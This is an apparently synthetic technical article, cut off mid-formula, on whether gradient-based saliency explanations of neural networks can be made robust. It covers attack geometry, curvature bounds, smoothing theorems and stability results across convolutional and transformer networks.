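# Can gradient-based explanations of neural networks be made robust? Defences, proofs and their limits in deep networks

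## What is a gradient explanation, and what would make it robust?

A gradient explanation of a neural network is a set of scores, one for each input feature, computed by differentiating the network's output with respect to its input. A feature scores high if a slight change in it would change the output a lot. For an image, the features are pixel values, and the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Developers use these maps to debug classifiers, and a doctor might consult one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

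These maps can be much less stable than the predictions they accompany. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a pathology image that a network correctly labels malignant. A second image looks identical to the first and gets the same correct label, but its map highlights a quite different piece of tissue. A clinician who used the map to choose a biopsy site would cut in a different place. Ghorbani and colleagues constructed such pairs deliberately, and recent work such as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still starts from the same problem.

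Whether gradient explanations can be made robust depends on the explanation, the network and the kind of change considered, and published results differ on all three.

### Four explanations and a worked example

For a classifier, the output to explain, f(x), is usually the score of the predicted class before softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) instead differentiate the negative log-probability. A probability depends on the scores of all classes, so this choice can alter the map.

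The plain gradient is the vector of partial derivatives:

h(x) = ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

The case for reading the gradient as an explanation comes from linear models. If f(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters in every image. A deep network is not linear, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates it near a given image by its first-order Taylor expansion, in which the gradient takes the place of w. The resulting map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the colour channels.

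Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

h(x) = x ⊙ ∇f(x)

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero. A feature whose value is already zero always scores zero, however strongly the network responds to it.

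Integrated Gradients (IG) replaces the single derivative at x by an average along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline x⁰, a neutral input such as a black image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and proved that its scores add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), a property they call completeness. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and they report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

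SmoothGrad averages as well, but over random noise around the input:

h(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), who introduced the method in *SmoothGrad*, had noticed a version of the pathology puzzle that involves no attacker. They moved in tiny steps from one image to a slightly noisy copy that looks identical. The network classified every image along the path correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They reasoned that a local average of the derivatives would mean more than the value at any one point. Averaging more than about 50 samples brought little visible gain.

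A small function makes the differences concrete. Sundararajan and colleagues use 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to show how a plain gradient can miss a feature that matters. Adding a second input gives

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

The output is 4 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 when x₁ is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1, so it is 0 at the input. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 for every positive x₂. The plain gradient is therefore (0, 1), and gradient times input is (0, 3). For IG, the path runs through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 on the first half of the path, where x₁ is below 1, and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives x₁ a score of 1. The score for x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3.

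| Explanation at (2, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1, many samples | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

Only the IG scores sum to the actual change in output, 4, as completeness requires. SmoothGrad gives x₁ a small score because about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the function still responds to x₁. All the rows are correct, but they measure different properties of the same function, and a proof that one of them is stable does not necessarily apply to the others.

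### Kinks, curvature and the number of layers

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, with a kink in between. A network of ReLUs is consequently piecewise linear, and its gradient, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, is piecewise constant: it keeps one value throughout a region of the input space and jumps at the border. Softplus is the smooth counterpart,

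softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

and its slope, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), rises gradually from 0 to 1. The larger β is, the closer the curve lies to ReLU; at z = 0, where the two are furthest apart, the gap is ln(2)/β. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, build a defence on this, β-smoothing, which computes the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU and a small β.

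The Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of the output with respect to the input, describes how fast the gradient changes. For a small step δ, the new gradient is roughly ∇f(x) + Hδ, so the norm of H, the largest factor by which it can stretch a step, limits how far the gradient moves nearby. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the input Hessian a direct measure of the robustness of gradient explanations. This measure fails for ReLU networks. Their class scores have a Hessian that is zero inside every linear region and does not exist at the borders, so a value of zero does not show that the gradient is stable. For this reason, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) estimates Hessian norms only for softplus networks.

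A Lipschitz bound extends the idea from tiny steps to steps of any size. It is a number L such that

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs in some region. According to *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced a local form of this condition as a criterion for explanations.

Replacing the two ReLUs in the worked example with softplus shows how such a bound can be useful and how it can fail. The second derivative of softplus is β · s(1 − s), which never exceeds β/4, so L = β/4 is a valid bound for the plain gradient. With β = 1, moving the input by 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.025. With β = 100, the same calculation gives 2.5. But both partial derivatives always lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient can never change by more than √2, about 1.41. The bound of 2.5 is therefore correct but vacuous, since it rules nothing out.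 For ReLU itself, no finite L exists in any region that contains a kink.

Papers count layers differently. A one-layer network is one weighted sum of the inputs followed by one nonlinearity, with no hidden layer. Dombrowski and colleagues use the term in this sense for relu(w·x). A one-hidden-layer network has a layer of hidden units and then an output layer that combines them, and many papers call it a two-layer network. The worked example is a network of this kind with two hidden units. The gradient of relu(w·x) is either w or zero, so whenever it is nonzero it points in the same direction. In the example, each hidden unit switches on or off separately, so the gradient has four possible values and can change direction. Some published theorems about explanations hold only for one-layer networks, while practical image classifiers have many layers.

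### The robustness problem

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. For an input x and a network with fixed weights, find the perturbation δ that

maximises D(h(x), h(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and label(x + δ) = label(x)

D measures how much the explanation has changed. An explanation is robust at x, for a given ε, if no allowed δ makes D large. Each part of the definition involves a choice.

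The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single feature, so the limit ε applies to every pixel separately. Other work limits the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of δ, and the two limits are not directly comparable. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting all 150,528 values by 1/255 of their range gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.5. A guarantee for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 would not cover this shift, although it is hardly visible.

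If only the label has to stay the same, the network's confidence could still fall from 95% to 40%, and a changed map might accurately reflect a different computation. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the whole vector of class outputs to stay approximately constant. Their attacker also tries to bring the explanation close to a target map chosen in advance, whereas in Ghorbani and colleagues' formulation any large change is enough.

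The definition concerns the worst case, whereas *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures the average change in the explanation under small Gaussian noise. A linear model passes both tests because its gradient is w at every input. For other networks, the average change can be small even if the explanation changes sharply in a few directions, and an attacker needs only one of them. Average stability is still the right measure for someone worried about sensor noise rather than sabotage.

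Robustness of the explanation is also separate from robustness of the prediction, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Explainability*. They want an explanation to remain stable under small changes that do not affect the decision, and to change markedly when an attack alters the decision. A method that returned the same map for every image would satisfy the formal definition but explain nothing, so explanations also need faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the network computes. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) disputes that two inputs that look alike to a person are necessarily similar for the network.

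### Measuring the change

Most studies use one of four measures for D. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that remain among the top k after the perturbation. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete ordering of the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves: it is the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it too runs from −1 to 1. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from image processing, compares the maps window by window. If m and m′ are the mean scores in a window of the two maps, v and v′ the variances and c the covariance, then

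SSIM = (2mm′ + a)(2c + b) / ((m² + m′² + a)(v + v′ + b))

with small constants a and b that keep the denominator away from zero. The final value is the average over all windows, with 1 for identical maps. Unlike the other three, SSIM depends on where in the image the scores lie.

These measures can disagree widely. Suppose four features have scores of 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, which a perturbation changes to 0.70, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The Pearson correlation between the two sets is 0.99 because the one large score did not change, but the rank correlation is only 0.2. Top-1 overlap is 100% and top-2 overlap is 50%. An author could present the same perturbation as harmless or serious by choosing a different measure, so a robustness figure means little unless the measure is named and, for top-k overlap, the value of k is given.

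### Kinds of guarantee and kinds of attacker

Claims that a method makes explanations robust vary in strength. Often the evidence is experimental, showing that the explanation changed less under certain attacks than it did without the defence. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, stress that such defences have no theoretical guarantee. An untested attack may still succeed, especially an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

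An analytic bound is a theorem that limits how much the explanation can change for a whole class of networks, usually by a constant times the distance between the inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues prove one for softplus networks, with a constant that depends on the weights. The theorem shows which quantities matter, for instance that a smaller β tightens the bound. Guaranteeing robustness for a particular image also requires computing the constant for the specific network, and the resulting bound may be too loose to be useful.

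A certificate is a proof, for a particular image, that no perturbation within a stated size can change the explanation by more than a stated amount. Anani and colleagues, for example, certify that individual pixels stay inside or outside the top K per cent for every perturbation below a given ℓ2 length. This type of certificate relies on random sampling, so it holds with a chosen confidence, written 1 − α. It also covers a smoothed version of the explanation, not the original map.

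All of this assumes that the attacker can touch only the input. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, separate that case from one in which the attacker controls the model. Write h(f, x) for the explanation of network f at input x. Input manipulation replaces x by a nearby x′ such that

f(x′) ≈ f(x) but h(f, x′) ≠ h(f, x)

Model manipulation leaves the inputs alone and replaces the weights θ by θ′, such that for all inputs x in the data

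f_θ′(x) ≈ f_θ(x) but h(f_θ′, x) ≠ h(f_θ, x)

Anyone who can submit an image can manipulate the input, but manipulating the model requires access to the weights. The company that trained the network has that access, and it may have reasons to want a harmless-looking explanation when an auditor asks for one. Lipschitz bounds and certificates treat the weights as fixed, so they don't limit how much a change of weights can alter the map.

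## How can the explanation change when the prediction does not?

When the weights are fixed, an attacker can change only the image, and must alter the gradient without changing the output. Ghorbani and colleagues did this in 2017, and Dombrowski and colleagues in 2019, on convolutional networks that were then standard but are now dated. The geometry behind their results applies to any nonlinear network, and researchers have also found unstable explanation maps in newer architectures in studies from 2025 and 2026.

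### The experiments of 2017 and 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained convolutional network, classified all of them correctly. The researchers explained its predictions with the plain gradient, with IG and with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. They divided every map by its total score, so that only the relative importance of the pixels counted.

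Their baseline used random noise instead of an attack. They randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from each pixel value, which is about 3% of the usual range from 0 to 255. For all three methods, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated maps of an image with about 50,000 pixels would share about 20 of their top 1,000, so the maps were still related, but most of the top pixels had been replaced. Top-k overlap overstates the visible change because it counts a pixel as lost even if its neighbour has taken its place. The noise reshuffled local pockets of high scores but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

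Optimised perturbations changed the maps far more than noise of the same size. The attack repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the difference between the old map and the new one, then keeps the version with the largest difference that still has the original label. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several measures of difference. Lowering the scores of the most important pixels and pushing the map's centre of mass as far away as possible had similar effects on top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation, but moving the centre of mass produced the changes that a person notices most. The attack could also move the scores into a region chosen in advance. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but all three maps now highlighted a cloud above it. The network's confidence did not change significantly in these experiments. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, though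 the attack still altered its maps.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and reproduced an entire map of their choice. Their method searches for an image x′ close to x that makes the following sum small:

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here hᵗ is the target map and g(x) is the vector of all class outputs. The first term penalises distance between the explanation and the target, the second penalises changes in the outputs, and γ sets the balance between them. The target was the explanation of a second, randomly chosen image, so a picture of a dog could be given the map of a cat.

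They ran this on VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, with 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. Three were the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG. The others were guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which pass scores back through the layers by modified rules. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets as measured by SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001. Results for the plain gradient were comparable on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

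It is debatable how new this attack was. In a review that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, a referee objected that Ghorbani and colleagues had already introduced targeted attacks, but adjusted the score after the authors replied. The practical difference is still considerable. Drawing attention to a region can make an explanation misleading, but matching a whole map lets the attacker forge one that looks like the genuine explanation of another image.

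The search for an image that changes the gradient needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Both groups therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, where the manipulation still worked. So although the gradient is constant within each linear piece of a ReLU network, it changes enough between pieces for a smooth approximation to guide the search.

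### Why the gradient can turn while the output stands still

A small step δ changes the gradient by roughly H δ and the output by roughly ∇f(x) · δ. The attacker wants to change the gradient a lot without changing the output. To a first approximation, any step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the output unchanged, and an image with 150,528 values has 150,527 independent directions that meet this condition. In a linear network H is zero, so no step would change the gradient. But if the network is curved in at least one of these directions, a step in that direction changes the explanation.

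The same formula shows why an optimised perturbation changes the explanation more than random noise does. H stretches steps by different amounts in different directions, and an attacker picks the direction it stretches most, while random noise spreads equally over all directions. If all the curvature lay in one direction out of 150,528, a random step would typically have only 1/388 of the effect of an optimal step of the same length. The SqueezeNet maps changed a great deal under noise alone, which suggests that the network is curved in many directions.

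This inference is rough because the approximation holds only for small steps. A perturbation of 8 per pixel is hard to see, but its ℓ2 length is not small: about 12 when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the high dimension of images together with the non-linearity of the network, and they support this with a calculation for a one-layer network. They also found that explanations were less fragile for the small images of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet images, as one would expect if dimension matters. But the CIFAR-10 network also had a different architecture, which could have contributed to the result.

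One could still suspect that the directions that change the explanation most are also those that change the output most, in which case every strong attack would give itself away. In a one-layer network this is indeed so. Ghorbani and colleagues show how a hidden layer separates the two. Take a network with hidden weight vectors wⱼ, output weights vⱼ and a smooth activation φ:

f(x) = Σ vⱼ · φ(wⱼ·x)

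∇f(x) = Σ vⱼ · φ′(wⱼ·x) · wⱼ

H δ = Σ vⱼ · φ″(wⱼ·x) · (wⱼ·δ) · wⱼ

If the weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, the step that changes the gradient most points along the weight vector of a single hidden unit, the one with the largest value of |vⱼ φ″(wⱼ·x)| · ‖wⱼ‖². The gradient combines the weight vectors of all active units. If 100 units contribute equally to it, the angle between the two directions is 84 degrees, and a step along the single weight vector changes the output only a tenth as much as an equally long step along the gradient. Real weight vectors are not perpendicular, so Ghorbani and colleagues also measured this angle for 1,000 images on a softplus version of their CIFAR-10 network. They conclude that the fragility of an explanation can be orthogonal to that of the prediction.

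Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same situation geometrically. All inputs that give the same output form a surface, much as all points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest uphill direction is perpendicular to the contour line. A walker who follows a contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns wherever the line bends. On a circular contour of radius r, a walk of length s turns it by s/r radians, so on a tighter bend a shorter walk turns it by the same angle.

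The attacker does the same in many more dimensions, moving along the surface of constant output to a place where it faces another way. In a direction u along the surface, where u has length 1, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

uᵀ H u / ‖∇f(x)‖

which connects the geometric picture to the Hessian. The division by the length of the gradient matters. Where the output hardly responds to the input, the gradient is a short arrow, and a modest change is enough to turn a short arrow a long way. An image in a flat region of the network can therefore have a very unstable map even if the Hessian there is not unusually large.

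### A kink in a two-input network

ReLU networks are the extreme case, because their surfaces of constant output consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature diverges. A network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to show the effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For positive inputs the only kink lies on the line x₁ = x₂. Where x₁ is larger, the last unit is off and the function is 3x₁ + x₂. Where x₂ is larger, the unit is on and the function becomes x₁ + 3x₂. Moving each input by 0.002 is enough to get from one side to the other:

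| Input | Output | Plain gradient | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.001, 0.999) | 4.002 | (3, 1) | x₁ |
| (0.999, 1.001) | 4.002 | (1, 3) | x₂ |

The output is exactly the same at both points, but the ranking has reversed and the gradient has turned by 53 degrees. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output can change by at most the length of the step times the steepest slope along the way. That limit is less than 0.01 here, and it does not apply to changes in the gradient.

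Gradient times input changes in the same way, from (3.003, 0.999) to (0.999, 3.003). IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same two results, because the straight paths from the baseline to the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the kink and the gradient is constant along each. If the kink crossed the path partway along, a small step would shift the crossing point only slightly and the IG scores would hardly change. Averaging along a path therefore removes only some instabilities, which may be part of why IG was harder to attack than the plain gradient but could still be attacked successfully.

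A practical classifier has a great many hidden units, each with its own kink, and even a short step can cross many of these kinks. But a given ReLU network has only finitely many linear pieces, and therefore finitely many possible gradients, so there is always a largest jump in the gradient. In the example it is √8, or about 2.8. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the two attack papers as showing that, for typical inputs, the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large. Neither paper proves this, though both report damaging perturbations found by searching on samples of images.

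Both gradients in the table are also correct, since each describes how the function changes around the point where it was computed. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore attribute the fragility to the network and not to the explanation method.

### The curvature theorem

For smooth networks, Dombrowski and colleagues turn the geometric argument into a bound, their Theorem 1. It concerns the normalised gradient,

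n(x) = ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

which keeps the relative importance of the features and drops the overall scale. The theorem holds under these conditions:

- All non-linearities in the network are softplus with sharpness β.
- The two inputs p and p₀ lie on the same surface of constant output, so f(p) = f(p₀) exactly.
- Both lie within a chosen radius of p, and the part of the surface inside that radius is connected.
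- On that part of the surface, the norm of the gradient is never below some number c > 0.

Then

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

where λ_max is the curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on that part of the surface, and d is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from p to p₀ that never leaves the surface. The first inequality adds up the turning along the path, which at each point cannot be faster than the largest curvature allows. The second replaces the curvature, which is hard to compute, by the sharpness β times a constant C that depends on the weights.

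The kink example shows how the bound behaves. With softplus units, the sharp corner becomes a narrow bend. For large β its greatest curvature is β/√8, or about 0.35β, on the line where x₁ = x₂. The two inputs still have identical outputs, so the theorem applies to them. The table compares the bound from the true curvature with the actual change in the normalised gradient:

| β | Bound (largest curvature times distance) | Actual change |
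|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.89 |
| ReLU | no finite bound | 0.89 |

The bound is almost exact for β = 100 but vacuous for β = 10,000, where it is at least 2, the most that two vectors of length 1 can ever differ by. The theorem gives no bound for the original VGG-16, a ReLU network on which the attacks succeeded.

These figures use the true curvature, which is easy to calculate for two inputs. For a real network, one would have to use the second inequality, whose constant C can be much larger than necessary. The proof obtains C by multiplying the weight norms of all the layers, summing several such products and dividing by c. Even in the example, this method gives a constant of about 5.3, while the true value is 0.35, and a deep network has many more norms to multiply. Dividing by c also makes C grow without limit as the gradient approaches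 zero. The theorem includes no method for finding c, so one would have to establish it separately for the whole neighbourhood of each image.

An attacker's budget limits the straight-line distance between two images, but the theorem uses distance along the surface. If the surface is strongly folded, two almost identical images can be far apart along it, and the theorem then allows a large change in the explanation, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out. The theorem also does not describe the attack exactly, because a manipulated image keeps its output only approximately and so lies on a neighbouring surface. Finally, the theorem covers only the plain gradient, although the experiments included five other methods.

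The theorem establishes that, for fixed weights, the upper limit on the change in the explanation falls in proportion to β. Dombrowski and colleagues write that smaller values of β provably result in increased robustness, which is slightly stronger than what the theorem proves, because the actual change need not shrink when its upper limit does. A NeurIPS referee raised a related problem. A network trained with softplus from the beginning will have different weights from the ReLU version, so its bound is not guaranteed to be smaller.

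### Evidence from newer networks

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are no longer typical image classifiers. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), vision transformers now dominate computer vision. These networks divide an image into patches and relate all the patches to one another through a mechanism called attention. They normally use a smooth activation function called GELU instead of ReLU, as Mehrpanah and colleagues point out. They have no kinks like those in the example, so any fragility in their gradients must come from ordinary curvature.

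Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, tested a pre-trained vision transformer, ViT-B/16, next to the convolutional ResNet-18. Their attack needs no access to the weights. It takes an image from the class that the network considers second most likely and blends a faint trace of its most salient pixels into the original. They measured the change in a map as the sum of all absolute differences, as a percentage of the original map's total. For plain gradient maps, with a blend of 3% and the top fifth of the salient features, they obtained these averages:

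| Network | Change in map, attack | Change in map, Gaussian noise | Change in confidence, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56% | 46% | 1.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58% | 30% | 0.9% |

At a blend of 15%, the transformer's maps changed more than ResNet-18's (119% against 82%), although its confidence moved less (6.5% against 9.6%). On ResNet-18, however, the attack was only moderately better than noise. Another weakness is that the measure counts a map as changed when it becomes uniformly brighter, even if the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

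Nishankar and colleagues compared eight pre-trained networks on 1,000 images without any attack. They applied three small random perturbations to each image and recorded the largest resulting change in the map. This measure is called max-sensitivity, and lower values mean more stable maps. For the plain gradient, the average was 0.77 on the convolutional ResNet-50 and 2.69 on ViT-B/16. The other six networks, including several newer transformers and hybrids, scored between 0.79 and 1.24, so the high value is specific to ViT-B/16 rather than typical of transformers. With IG, the two networks were much closer, at 0.89 for ResNet-50 and 1.11 for ViT-B/16. The averages all come from a single random seed, and a few extreme images inflate some values in the comparison.

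Mehrpanah and colleagues report the opposite order. They searched for the worst perturbation of each image and measured how far it turned the normalised gradient, on a scale from 0 to about 2, with a deduction if the prediction changed. The average was 0.61 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.11 for ViT-B/16. If the predictions stayed fixed, these values correspond to turns of about 36 and 6 degrees.

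The results need not conflict, because the studies differ in many respects. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, whereas Nishankar and colleagues used public pre-trained ones. In the transformer that scored 0.11, ReLU had replaced the usual smooth activation. One group differentiated log-probabilities and looked for the worst case, while the other sampled three random perturbations per image. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that the learning rate strongly affects the stability of the gradient, so two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently. We therefore cannot say in general that gradient explanations are more fragile, or less fragile, in transformers than in convolutional networks. Researchers have found networks in both families whose maps change considerably while the prediction stays nearly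 the same.

Models that link images to text show a related weakness, though the evidence bears less directly on gradients. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked three versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Most of their heat maps show the similarity between each image patch and a text, which is not a gradient explanation, and they illustrate the effect on gradient-based maps only with pictures. On ImageNet, the highest-scored patches before and after the attack overlapped by 45% to 55%, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, while no class probability moved by more than about 0.004. The attack was much less effective on another dataset, Flickr30k, where the overlap stayed between 73% and 87%. It is also uncertain why the attack works. They credit the part of the objective that targets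 the heat map, but removing that part in a separate test lowered the overlap from 79% to 72%, so the map changed more without it.

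## What has been proved for one-layer networks, and why do the proofs stop there?

Two equalities from 2019 often serve as theoretical support for methods that stabilise gradient explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and β-smoothing produce the same explanation map. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proved that training a network for stable Integrated Gradients scores is the same as training it for robust predictions. Both results hold only for one-layer networks, and small counterexamples show that the equalities are false for deeper ones. One-layer networks also do not have the instability that makes explanations unreliable in practice, so a theory limited to them cannot account for it.

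### Averaging the gradients of a single ReLU

The smoothing theorem, which is Theorem 2 in Dombrowski's paper, concerns the network ReLU(w·x). It equates the SmoothGrad map, on the left, with the β-smoothed gradient, on the right:

average of ∇ReLU(w·(x − ε)) over the noise ε = ∇softplus_{β/‖w‖}(w·x)

The noise has a bell-shaped density known as the logistic distribution, which is narrower for larger β:

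p_β(ε) = β / (e^(βε/2) + e^(−βε/2))²

The proof is easiest to follow with a single input z. ReLU has slope 1 if the noisy input z − ε is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average slope is the probability that ε is smaller than z. For logistic noise this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is the slope of softplus_β at z.

With several inputs, the noise enters only through the weighted sum w·ε, which is ‖w‖ times the component of the noise along w. Stretching logistic noise by a factor of ‖w‖ divides its sharpness by ‖w‖. The smoothed gradient is therefore

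w / (1 + e^(−β(w·x)/‖w‖))

If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and β = 10, the sharpness is β/‖w‖ = 2. At a point where w·x = 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and the smoothed gradient is about (2.2, 2.9) instead of (3, 4). Without the division by ‖w‖, the factor would be 0.99 and the gradient would hardly be smoothed.

SmoothGrad normally uses Gaussian noise, not logistic noise. Dombrowski and colleagues match the two by setting the Gaussian width to σ = ln(2) · √(2π)/β, or 0.17 for β = 10, which makes the averaged ReLU and the softplus equal at the kink. With Gaussian noise, the factor in the example changes from 0.73 to 0.72, and for a one-layer network the two factors never differ by more than 0.015.

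The published proof contains a similarly small inaccuracy. It draws each component of the noise independently from p_β, but a weighted sum of independent logistic variables is not exactly logistic. Independent draws also give 0.72 in the example. The equality is exact if the component of the noise in every direction has density p_β. Such noise exists because a logistic distribution is a mixture of normal distributions of different widths.

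Dombrowski and colleagues stress that the theorem "only holds for a one-layer neural network". For deeper networks, they report only that the two methods produce visually similar maps. If the equality held for deep networks, a single gradient could replace the many that SmoothGrad needs.

### What a second nonlinearity changes

The theorem can be extended to a network with a hidden layer if the output layer only adds up the hidden units. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the theorem can be applied to each unit separately. Each unit then has its own sharpness, which is β divided by the length of its weight vector. In the kink example, 3 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the weight vectors have lengths 1, 1 and √2. SmoothGrad is therefore the gradient of a softplus network with sharpness β in the first two units and 0.71β in the third. Standard β-smoothing uses the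 same β for every unit, so it matches SmoothGrad only approximately, but adjusting β for each unit would make the match exact.

A second nonlinearity causes a more serious problem. Consider a stack of ReLUs applied one after another to a single input x. The output of the first ReLU is never negative, so the others leave it unchanged, and the stack computes max(0, x) however many layers it has. SmoothGrad depends only on the function that the network computes, so at x = 0 it gives a slope of ½ for any number of layers. β-smoothing instead replaces every ReLU in the stack, and L softplus functions in a row compute

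(1/β) · ln(L + e^(βx))

At x = 0 this function has slope 1/(L + 1), regardless of β:

| Layers | SmoothGrad at x = 0 | β-smoothing at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

This difference can reverse a ranking. In the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(x₁))) + 0.6 · ReLU(x₂)

x₁ passes through three layers and x₂ through one. At the origin, SmoothGrad gives the scores (0.5, 0.3) and ranks x₁ first, whereas β-smoothing gives (0.25, 0.3) and ranks x₂ first.

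The underlying reason is that averaging a composition of functions differs from composing their averages. SmoothGrad adds noise once, at the input, and averages after the noise has passed through the whole network. Since softplus_β(u) is the average of ReLU(u − ε) over logistic noise ε, β-smoothing in effect adds fresh noise before every ReLU and averages it out before the next layer. In the stack, a second ReLU leaves the first one's output unchanged, whereas a second softplus smooths the signal again.

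Smoothing only the first layer of the stack would make the β-smoothed gradient equal to SmoothGrad, but only because the other layers leave their input unchanged. In ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), the second layer does change its input, and no choice of sharpness for the two units makes them equal at every x.

There is an exact statement for deep networks, but it involves a different smooth network. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient of the network averaged over Gaussian noise:

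average of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇(average of f(x + ε))

The step only exchanges the derivative and the average, so it works for a network of any depth. The averaged function is the convolution of f with the noise, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats SmoothGrad's finite set of samples as an estimate of this convolution. For a single ReLU and logistic noise, the convolution is a softplus, which gives the one-layer theorem. But replacing each ReLU in a deep network with a softplus does not generally give the convolution of that network with the noise.

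Wang and colleagues describe the earlier result as showing that a softplus gradient approximates SmoothGrad in one-hidden-layer networks, but the published theorem covers only a single unit. The approximation is still reasonable for a hidden layer with a purely additive output, because the only discrepancy there is in the sharpness of the individual units.

### Robust attributions, adversarial training and soft margins

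The training theorem, Theorem 3 in Chen's paper, uses IG in an unusual way. Chen and colleagues explain the training loss ℓ instead of a class score, and their path runs from the original input x to a perturbed input x′ instead of starting at a neutral baseline. By completeness, the resulting scores add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so they distribute the change in the loss over the features. Training then minimises the average, over all training examples, of

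ℓ(x) + λ · max size(IG(x, x′))

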